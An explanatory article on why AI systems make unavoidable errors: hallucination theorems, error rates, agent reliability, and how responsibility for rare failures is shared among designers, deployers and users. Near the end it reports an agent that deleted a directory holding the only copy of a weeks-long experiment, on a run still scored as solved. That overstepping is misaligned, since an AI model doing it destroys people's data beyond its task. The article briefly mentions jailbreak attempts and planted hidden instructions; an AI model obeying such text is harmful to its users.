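# Unavoidable errors in AI systems and the responsibility of their designers for rare failures

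## What is an error rate in an AI system, and why does it raise a question of responsibility?

AI systems that learn from data sometimes do the wrong thing, and a system's error rate is the share of cases in which it does. Many of these systems are also stochastic, meaning they draw their outputs from learned probabilities, so the same question can get different answers each time. Companies release them knowing that the error rate is above zero, because a system that is usually right can still be very useful. When an error injures someone or costs them money, the company may answer that the technology unavoidably makes such errors and that nobody could have prevented this one. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about how far that excuses the company.

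### How a learned system produces an output

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each word that might come next, picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this procedure for the company's model, Claude, with one refinement. Claude picks only from the most likely words, as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The threshold excludes nonsense but not plausible mistakes. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.93 as the next word after "The capital of Australia is", and gives "Sydney" 0.05. Both words can still be picked, and the model will wrongly name Sydney in about five runs out of a hundred.

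The probabilities come from training, in which engineers adjust the parameters of a flexible mathematical function until its predictions fit a large set of examples. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain this with a curve fitted to eleven slightly inaccurate measurements. Where the measurements lie close together, the fitted curve nearly matches the true one. In a wide gap between two measurements, no data constrain the curve, so it can be far from the true one, but it still gives a value for every point. Language models go wrong in a similar way. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that was given a riddle about a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", and asked how the surgeon was related to the boy. It answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. A very similar riddle, to which "mother"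 is the right answer, is common on the web, so the training data had made the wrong answer the probable one.

A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, can make errors even without a random draw. One that reads photographs of moles computes a probability of cancer for each and flags those above a cut-off that its designer has chosen. The same photograph will normally get the same verdict every time, but some harmless moles score above the cut-off and some cancers score below it. With a lower cut-off, the classifier misses fewer cancers but gives more healthy people a false alarm. A driving system continually makes similar estimates of what an object is and where it is heading, and uses them to steer and brake.

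### Bugs and statistical errors

Ordinary software also fails, but usually because someone made a mistake that others can find. Anthropic described three such bugs, which made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The second, a faulty setting, occasionally gave a high probability to words that rarely belong, so Thai characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third, a fault in a compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions), sometimes excluded the most probable word from selection. Engineers traced each bug, then corrected the code or reversed the change that had triggered it.

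Nobody can do quite the same for the surgeon riddle, because no line of code contains the mistake. Engineers can add training examples and the error rate may fall, but they are shifting probabilities across the whole model, and another question may now come out wrong. Emanuel Moss, in *Trust Is Not Enough*, traces statistical errors to several sources. Developers may have too few examples of some group of people. They may have measured the wrong thing, as when they take the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill the patient is. Better data or a better statement of the problem can in principle cure both. But some of what these systems predict is itself partly random, and there the error rate has a floor that no amount of data will lower. (For some kinds of system there are also mathematical proofs that some error must remain.)

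The two kinds of failure can look identical from the outside. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on circumstances unrelated to the user's question, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting. A company less willing to investigate could have attributed the failures to chance.

### What "99.99 percent correct" leaves out

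A percentage of this kind is meaningful only if we know what is being counted. If a model gets 99.99 percent of its *words* right and writes 500-word answers, roughly one answer in twenty contains a wrong word, assuming that errors are independent. If it gets 99.99 percent of its *answers* right, one answer in ten thousand is wrong. If a machine behaves properly in 99.99 percent of its *hours*, it has one bad hour in about fourteen months of continuous running. If the percentage refers to *users*, it could mean that one person in ten thousand consistently gets bad results.

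An error can affect a much larger share of users than of requests, as happened with Anthropic's routing bug. The bug affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model when it began and 16 percent in the worst hour, but about 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Stadelmann and colleagues give an industrial example, a visual inspection system that classifies 95 percent of image patches correctly. A large item takes 30 patches to cover, so if errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 percent. If the mistakes cluster on a few difficult items, fewer items will be affected.

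An error rate also requires specifying the inputs and defining an error. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim about reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a statement of the conditions of use, and documented evidence, and that the evidence may no longer apply whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. Their example is California's records of driverless-car tests from December 2017 to November 2019, which contain 479 "disengagements" by four companies. A disengagement is an exit from self-driving mode, not a crash. The companies also rank differently by disengagements per mile than by total disengagements, since a company that tests more has more occasions to fail.

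*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models published in November 2026, illustrates most of these points. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times, then calculated how often a single answer was right and how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each variant in a family four times. The results for the five best models are as follows.

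| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The average in the right-hand column is 85.8 percent. Both columns describe the same models on the same questions, and a designer could truthfully advertise either.

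GPT-6.2 Astra answers correctly 97.8 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get sixteen out of sixteen answers right only about 70 percent of the time. It does much better than that because its failures are concentrated on the same questions. Allowing it four tries at a question and counting any success raises its score only to 97.9 percent, so most of its errors have little to do with chance. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the sixteen-answer measure came from questions that a model failed on every run, and about half from questions that it sometimes got right. The distinction bears on responsibility because a tester who asks the right question can find a repeatable failure before a customer does.

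The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal to answer as a failure because they consider the questions harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 63.0 percent on the sixteen-answer measure under that rule and would score 67.4 percent without it. Pan and colleagues, considering cases where a system lacks support for a conclusion, count abstaining or passing the case to a person as reliable behaviour. Settings also affect the error rate. GPT-6.2 Astra falls from 92.4 to 74.3 percent at its low reasoning setting, so whoever chooses the cheaper setting is also choosing an error rate.

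None of these figures is the error rate in everyday use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which makes the exam harder for models than the questions they ordinarily get. People working alone and without tools got 90.8 percent of the original questions right on a single attempt, so an error rate above zero does not prove bad work. The rate also doesn't show what the errors are like. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that average accuracy cannot distinguish a system that fails on known tasks from one that fails at random equally often, or a formatting slip from a deleted file.

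### Who might be responsible, and in what sense

Three parties come up throughout the debate. The *designer* is the company that builds and releases the system. The *deployer* is an organisation, such as a hospital or an airline, that uses the system in its own product or work. The *user* is the person who gives the system its task or relies on its output. One company can be both designer and deployer, and the injured person may be none of the three, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian.

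"Responsible" also has several meanings, and people arguing about AI often shift between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* criticizes the confusion of responsibility with liability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the meanings using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Suppose a hospital's classifier labels a malignant mole harmless and the patient's treatment starts too late.

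Someone is *causally responsible* for a harm if their conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause it. The company that trained the classifier, the hospital that bought it and the doctor who relied on it all meet this test. This does not establish that any of them is to blame, because people often cause harm without being at fault.

*Moral responsibility* requires more. According to Porter and colleagues, the actor must have caused the harm, had a practical choice not to cause it (the control condition), and been able to foresee the consequences (the knowledge condition). To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. Some duties come with a role, such as a safety engineer's duty to test for dangerous failures.

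*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for the harm. In negligence, the most common route to liability in English-speaking countries, the patient has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused a harm of the kind that the duty covers. Under strict liability, the patient does not have to show that the defendant was careless. A company can therefore owe money for an accident that no one would blame it for. It can also deserve blame in cases where no court would order it to pay.

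The classifier can only be a cause of an error. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, because they cannot choose to act otherwise, or liable, because no legal system treats them as persons.

### The excuse that errors are inevitable

The worry that computers would let people avoid responsibility is older than today's AI. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, or obstacles to anyone answering for a harm. First, so many people and components go into a computer system that no one person seems to have caused a failure ("many hands"). Second, programmers regard bugs as inevitable, so a bug looks like nobody's fault. Third, people blame the computer and stop looking for the humans behind it. Fourth, software companies claim strong ownership rights over their products while disclaiming liability for what the products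 do.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the four barriers to machine learning. Cooper and colleagues concede that calling an error a bug, which may have been an obvious dodge in 1996, is now a more believable excuse, because many experts regard misclassification and random variation as part of how learned systems work. Their example is a tumour detector that is 94 percent accurate both in testing and in use. When it misses a tumour, the engineers can say that the system is performing as promised. If the patient replies that the promise was about the average and the harm was to one person, the engineers can call that single error a bug. Cooper and colleagues object that people chose the margin of error, and that treating it as a fixed property of the machine hides that choice.

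They are right that somebody chose 94 percent, but that does not make it a bad choice, and a doctor working without the detector might miss more tumours. Their better evidence is that what counts as inevitable changes over time. After new debugging tools appeared, some bugs that had been considered bad luck came to be seen as sloppy work. Researchers could likewise have dismissed unfair treatment of minorities as an inherent feature of machine learning, but many of them worked to reduce it instead.

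One remaining defence for the designer is that nobody is responsible for what they could not avoid. If blame requires control, and some errors will occur whatever the designer does, then harm from those errors is no one's fault. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to be owed an answer but no person meets the conditions for blame. The weak point in this defence is the step from "some error was bound to happen" to "the designer could not have avoided this harm", because a designer can also delay a release, restrict how customers use the system, or add a check that catches wrong outputs.

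The other defence is that somebody is responsible, but that person is the user. If the designer provided a warning or a means of stopping the system, such as a kill switch, and the user went ahead anyway, then on this view knowledge and control had passed to the user, and responsibility with them. Some users do ignore plain warnings, and the argument has force in those cases. Cooper and colleagues warn of "the human user as scapegoat", and cite the way blame has shifted to drivers after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. The strength of the defence depends largely on whether the warning gave users information they could act on, and whether the person with the switch had time to notice the error and use it.

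## Can the errors be brought down to zero?

Since 2024 computer scientists have proved several theorems that support the excuse that some errors were bound to happen. The theorems concern *hallucinations*, the plausible but false statements that language models produce, and some writers have cited them as proof that nobody can stop AI systems from making things up. The theorems are correct, but each depends on assumptions about how the system works or what counts as an error, and a designer can often avoid the conclusion by building a different kind of system.

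### A theorem about every possible program

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove the most general of these theorems, strengthening a result that Xu and colleagues published in 2024. For some assignment of acceptable answers to questions, every language model gives unacceptable answers to infinitely many inputs, whatever its architecture and however much data its designers used. Roughly, they put all possible computer programs in one list and all possible inputs in another. For the first input, they rule out the first program's output as an acceptable answer, for the second input the outputs of the first two programs, and so on. Some acceptable answer always remains, because each step rules out only finitely many strings. But the fiftieth program is wrong on the fiftieth input and every later one, and every other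 program is likewise wrong from its own place in the list onward. Chance plays no part, because Suzuki and colleagues define a language model as a program that always gives the same output for the same input.

The "truth" in this proof, though, is constructed to make every program fail, and it need not resemble the truth about capitals or medicines. Even a program that always replies "I don't know" fails, because the construction rules out that reply too. Errors can also be infinite in number but very rare. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million characters, but hardly anyone will ever type one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, a designer who knows something about how long the inputs tend to be can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as desired. They conclude that when hallucinations cause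 trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is responsible.

It could be impossible to collect enough data. The companion theorem assumes nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another, so the data would in effect have to cover nearly every question people are likely to ask.

### Why a model trained on true sentences writes false ones

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a more realistic case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They study *base models*, which are language models after pretraining, the stage in which engineers fit the model to a very large body of text. They show that the model will produce falsehoods even if all of this text is true.

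Their method is to compare writing answers with a simpler task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Imagine a pile of candidate answers. Half are true answers, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and half are false answers picked at random. A language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every answer. We count an answer as "valid" if its probability is above a certain cut-off and as an "error" if not. A model that sorts badly must also write badly. In the journal version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the relation is

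err ≥ 2·err_iiv − k/K − δ

- err is the share of the model's own answers that are false.
- err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- k is the largest number of valid answers that any one question has, and K is the smallest number of false answers that any one question has. The cut-off is a probability of 1/K.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the answers above the cut-off, and compare the total probability that the model gives them with the total that the training text gives them. The difference is δ.

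The proof covers the two kinds of sorting mistake. In the first, the model puts a false answer above the cut-off. It then produces that answer with a probability above 1/K, while the answer makes up at most 1/(2K) of the pile for its question, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. In the second, the model puts true answers below the cut-off. If it is well calibrated, it gives the answers below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training text does. There are at most k true answers among them, each with a probability of 1/K or less, so the true ones have a combined probability of at most k/K and the rest of the total goes to false answers.

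Suppose, for example, that every question asks for the birthday of someone the training text never mentions, and that people who answer such questions always give a date. There are 364 wrong dates, so K is 364. The right date and "I don't know" are both valid, so k is 2. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off. It therefore rejects every date in the pile, which is correct for the false half and wrong for the true half, so err_iiv is 0.5. Nothing lies above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

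Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much probability to the answers above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its fit to the training text, and pretraining adjusts the model to improve that fit. Later stages of training can undo this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, in which engineers reward the model for preferred answers.

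### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many questions a model can only guess at, as it would a stranger's birthday. Suppose you read 100 mentions of birthdays, and 20 of them concern people whose birthday comes up only once. Then the chance that the next mention concerns somebody new is about 20 percent. The *singleton rate* is the share of training examples whose question comes up just once, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate cannot be much lower than this.

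With 100 million training examples, 364 wrong dates per person and a singleton rate of 20 percent, the formula in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" subtracts 0.5 points from that rate for the number of wrong dates and 1.5 points for sampling error. That leaves a minimum error rate of 18 percent, with 99 percent confidence. The paper also describes an algorithm that would keep the rate to about 20.1 percent, so the calculated minimum is close to the lowest rate a model can achieve. For facts that the text repeats often, such as the capitals of countries, the singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem does not rule out a model that is always right.

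If the same model replies "I don't know" whenever it has not seen the birthday, it makes no false statements. But the training text gives a date in those 20 percent of cases and the model never does, so δ rises to 20 percent and the formula no longer requires any errors. Kalai and colleagues make the same point in the 2025 paper, writing that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". Companies do not have to sell base models. The theorem also assumes that facts are random and unrelated to each other, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. Real use departs from both assumptions.

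### Do the results survive without calibration?

A model could also escape the formula by being badly calibrated in some other way. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this does not help if the model keeps producing statements absent from its training data. They call the probability that a model produces such a statement its innovation rate. In their setting, if at most one unseen statement in a thousand is true, then on average at least 99.9 percent of the model's new statements are false, and more training text does not by itself fix this. Because true statements are rare among the unseen ones, a model that spreads its probability over many of them mostly produces false ones, and a model that puts all its probability on one has no way to pick a true one.

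This depends on the assumption that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum that appears nowhere in its data. Das and Srivastava also leave out prompts, and they count a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it. In a small experiment, they trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, then judged, with the help of four language models, whether each generated text could be a review. The share of generated texts that failed closely followed the share that were new. They add that feedback on a model's outputs, which their theory omits, may reduce hallucination while the model still produces new statements.

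A separate line of theory asks whether a learner can ever stop making errors. In the basic game, an opponent secretly picks a "language", meaning any infinite set of strings, from a known collection and reveals its members one at a time. After each one, the learner must produce a new string from the same set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that if the languages in the collection can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some learner makes only finitely many mistakes. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves that for any error rate, say 5 percent, there is a collection too large to number this way on which that is the lowest long-run rate any learner can achieve. On some collections, the opponent can prevent any learner from ever producing a correct string. I would not infer a failure rate for a commercial product from these results, since the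 game runs forever, the learner has unlimited computing power, and the collections that force a fixed error rate must include languages that no computer program could define.

Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, use the same game to work out what a learner must give up to reach zero errors. They rank the strings of a language by plausibility and give the learner credit only for strings it produces before a deadline, with later deadlines for less plausible strings. On some collections of languages, if the learner eventually stops making errors, the share of the language it produces on time repeatedly falls towards zero. If it may keep making errors at an ever-decreasing rate, it can produce half of the language on time, as long as the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank. Half is the most any learner can guarantee, because the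 opponent may reveal the other half first.

### Abstaining, looking up, narrowing and checking

An error-free system is easy to build if it does not have to do much. Kalai and colleagues describe one that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It answers stored questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does calculations such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the research, says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but that their accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions have no answer anyone could find.

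For a general-purpose model, abstaining has a measurable downside. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. They then added a check in which the model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The wrong-answer figures below are calculated from the scores the paper reports with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

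| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but also some right answers from every model. Errors remained because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. Whether it is worth losing right answers to avoid wrong ones depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 50 percent when L is 1 and 90 percent when L is 9. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for the capacity of a lift could do a lot. The researchers also told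 the models that abstaining would earn 75 or 90 percent of the credit for a right answer, which makes guessing worthwhile in the same cases as a penalty of three or nine points per error. Without the check, all four models still guessed so often that they would have scored better by never answering.

Companies have had a reason to tolerate this guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so on those a model that guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. On the factual questions above, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more right than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained. But o4-mini was wrong more than three quarters of the time, and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. Some of the error rate therefore comes from what developers choose to reward.

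Looking facts up helps with birthdays and other details that a model cannot work out. But the model can still guess when a search finds nothing useful, and search does not help with a miscalculation. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines the failure that remains, which it calls output-boundary misclassification, as the model presenting something it generated from learned patterns alone as though a document or a calculation supported it.

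Checking works best where a separate program can test the output. A proof checker accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from the stated rules. If a model writes ninety-nine faulty proofs and one good one, the user sees only the good one, even though the model's error rate is as high as before. This guarantee covers only what somebody has stated formally. A program that provably meets its specification will still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong. Nobody has a formal definition of good medical advice, so this method can't guarantee it.

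### Always taking the likeliest word

Language models pick words at random, but removing the randomness would not remove all their errors. A designer can set the model to take the most likely word every time. In the earlier example, where "Canberra" was far more likely than "Sydney", the model would then always name the right capital. But if training had left "Sydney" the more likely word, the model would name the wrong capital every time. The surgeon riddle is such a case, since the familiar wrong answer was the more likely one.

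Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each, and gives one answer a probability of 60 percent and the other 40 percent. If it is well calibrated, the more probable answer is right on 60 of the questions. If the model samples its answers according to these probabilities, it gets 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 right on average. If it always gives the more probable answer, it gets 60 right. Errors fall from 48 to 40, and the same 40 errors occur on every run. This method gains almost nothing when the question is a stranger's birthday, since the model will repeat one arbitrary date.

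Repeatable errors are easier for engineers to investigate. But everyone who asks the same question gets the same wrong answer, and asking again will not expose the mistake.

### Unfamiliar inputs and hostile users

All these error rates hold only for a particular mix of inputs, and users do not keep to it. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", a question that may be rare in training text and that some models can get wrong. A designer can collect more unusual examples, but the world also changes after release, as when a road authority introduces a new sign or a manufacturer changes a drug's packaging. Other questions are ambiguous. Someone who asks about phones may mean landlines, and if the model answers about mobile phones, nobody could detect the error from the question. In such cases the model would do better to ask what the user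 means.

Hostile users are a harder problem because they search for inputs that cause errors. Suzuki and colleagues say that errors can be confined to inputs with a tiny total probability, but that probability applies only when users are not trying to cause a failure. If each attempt to make a model give dangerous instructions has a one in a thousand chance of success, and the attempts are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed. The attacker may also be someone other than the user. Looking facts up can fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but it can also introduce a new way to fail, because the model may read a web page where someone has planted false information or hidden instructions.

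### Three senses of "unavoidable"

A company that calls an error unavoidable may mean that *no possible system* could have avoided it. This is true of some errors. No system can always predict a partly random outcome, and a system that has to act cannot always avoid error by abstaining. A car at speed must steer somewhere, and braking or handing control to the driver can also cause a crash. A system that only answers questions, however, can nearly always decline to answer.

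The company may instead mean that errors are unavoidable *for this design*. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Its prediction is based only on "out of", so it is the same for both sentences, although one should end with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". Across the two sentences, the model must be wrong at least half the time. More data cannot fix this, but a model that uses the whole sentence does not have the problem. A more recent example is counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the same company's R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts reliably.

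Finally, errors may be unavoidable given what the designer is willing to accept to prevent them. Preventing them may take more money or computing time, but it may also mean slower answers, a narrower product or more refusals.

Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot tells a customer the wrong maximum dose of a painkiller, and the chain says that language models unavoidably make mistakes. A program that copied the dose from the approved label, and sent all other questions to a pharmacist, would have avoided this one. A chatbot that composes its answers from learned probabilities will sometimes get a dose wrong, but the chain chose that design. The chain can reply that the safer program would have turned away too many customers, some of whom would then have guessed the dose themselves. That may well be a good reason, and it bears on whether the chain deserves blame, but the chain would need to show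 how many questions the safer program would have refused and how many wrong doses it would have prevented. Most practical appeals to unavoidability are likewise defenses of a design choice, because a narrower product, an extra check or a refusal was usually available.

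## How can a system that is right 99.99 percent of the time cause serious harm?

Suppose a designer has narrowed the product's scope and added checks, and the system still fails in one use out of 10,000. That is a remote risk to someone who uses it once. But if customers use it a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. The expected number of failures is n·p, where n is the number of uses and p is the probability that a use fails. This holds even if failures tend to occur in clusters.

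If each use of a system fails with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that failures are independent. Someone who uses a system that is right 99.99 percent of the time 20 times a day will use it 7,300 times in a year, so their chance of at least one failure that year is 1 − 0.9999⁷³⁰⁰, or about 52 percent. If the system is used a million times a day across all customers, the chance of even one day without a failure is effectively zero. The designer can therefore be sure that some customers will experience failures, but can't tell which ones.

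Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, have a much higher error rate. In February 2026 the startup Oumi tested them on 4,326 factual questions for The New York Times and found 91 percent of the answers accurate. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, and *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Times article, put the number of wrong answers at tens of millions an hour. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) used the same error rate and estimated 225 billion a year. Nine percent of 5 trillion is 450 billion, so the lower figure would be right if about half of all searches produced an overview. Google objected that the test contained mistakes and did not resemble what people search for, so the error rate is uncertain as well as the number of overviews.

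Wider use of a system increases the number of right answers as well as errors. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that Oumi's study did not test whether people would have found better answers without the overviews. If a system that fails once in 10,000 uses replaces a source that was wrong once in 1,000, errors fall from 1,000 to 100 per million uses.

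### Long chains of steps

Errors can also add up within a single task. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands. If an agent must get N steps right in a row, and each is independently right with probability p, its chance of getting them all right is pᴺ. At 99.99 percent per step, that chance falls below one half after about 6,931 steps. At 99 percent, it does so after only 69 steps (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*).

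Real agents are more likely to make an error right after another error, so their errors are not independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs, most of which had labels marking each step as correct or wrong. In software tasks, 3.0 percent of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4 percent after a wrong one. In tasks that involved operating a computer through typed commands, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a program is installed may issue one useless command after another.

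This seems to make long tasks riskier than the formula implies, but another experiment suggests the opposite. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 connected jobs involving simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a figure. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 94.9 percent of the jobs when it did them separately. If its failures were independent, it would complete 0.949²⁰, or about 35 percent, of the longest chains, but it completed 72.7 percent. The average for all the models was 74.4 percent, compared with a predicted 41.4 percent, after the researchers excluded two simulated settings in which no model completed the longest chain.

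We would expect both results if errors cluster. If each step depends only on the one before, the software figures imply that 0.03/(0.03 + 0.596), or 4.8 percent, of steps will be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 37 percent of 20-step runs would contain none. With clustering, 53 percent contain none. The average is about one wrong step per run in both cases, but clustering puts the errors in fewer runs, so a run with any errors has about 2.1 on average instead of 1.5. A customer is therefore less likely to get a flawed run than the formula implies, but a flawed run will probably contain more errors.

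Clustering may not fully explain either result. Wan and colleagues graded a chain only on its final job and on the earlier steps that later ones needed, so a model could do an intermediate job badly and still pass. They do not separate the effect of this lenient grading from that of clustering. For the software runs, Wang and colleagues note that a hard task can produce several errors in a row without one causing the next. But they also cite an experiment in which planting mistakes in a model's record of its earlier work lowered its later accuracy, so some errors do lead to others.

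Longer tasks can also be harder at every step. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten models on tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. On a score that gives partial credit, results fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Khanal and colleagues expected reliability to fall quickly partly because errors are correlated. But at a fixed average error rate, such correlation makes perfect runs more common, so the added difficulty of long software tasks is a better explanation.

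An agent can also correct its mistakes, which the formula pᴺ does not account for. After a first mistake, the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied still solved the task 72 percent of the time in software work but only 19 percent in computer use. An agent can use software tests to detect errors, whereas the computer-use environment gave less feedback. Wang and colleagues model the effect of repair on a 100-step task. At each step, there is a 3 percent chance of a new error and a 5 percent chance that an existing error makes the task impossible to complete. Without repair, about 10 percent of runs avoid that outcome. If the agent has a 25 percent chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60 percent do, although it makes new errors just as often.

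A designer who knows only the error rate per step can't work out how often a long task will fail. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks.

### How bad the failures are, and where they fall

Even an accurate failure rate per task is a poor measure of harm. Suppose that 99 of the 100 daily failures cost a dollar each to fix and the other costs $100,000. A designer who eliminated those 99 would cut the error rate by 99 percent but reduce the loss by only about 0.1 percent.

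Severe failures may not appear in the error rate. Rahman and colleagues looked for unsafe actions in all their runs, including those that had passed, and found 65. None was necessary for the task, and 75 percent were irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Limiting what an agent can delete would reduce this kind of harm even if the agent's accuracy stayed the same.

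The failures may also be concentrated among a few people. Imagine a voice-controlled phone service that fails in one call out of 10,000, where all the failures involve callers with a particular speech impairment, who make one call in 1,000. One in ten of their calls would fail, while other callers would have no failures. Failures in *APIFlow-Bench* were similarly concentrated. In 169 of the failed 20-job runs, the model did the work correctly and then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer, and 167 of these runs came from two of the nine simulated settings.

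Failures can also coincide. A system used a million times a day could fail about 100 times every day, or it could work perfectly for 27 years and then fail a million times in one day. The average failure rate is the same, but a hospital or a help desk that can handle 100 failures in a day may not be able to handle a million. Copies of one model are likely to fail together because they have the same weaknesses and may all encounter the same unusual event.

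San Francisco had a mild case of this in December 2025, when a power cut put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first, which is sensible for a single car. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, observed that some of the cars were blocking others, so clearing the street might mean moving them in a particular order, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of immobile cars in an earthquake,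 flood or fire.

Shared weaknesses also make backups less useful. Suppose a deployer uses two models to look for dangerous outputs, and each misses 1 percent of them. If the misses are independent, both models will miss only one dangerous output in 10,000. But as Wang and colleagues explain, the second model's value depends on how often it misses what the first missed, and copies of the same model tend to share errors. If the second model misses half of what the first missed, one dangerous output in 200 gets through.

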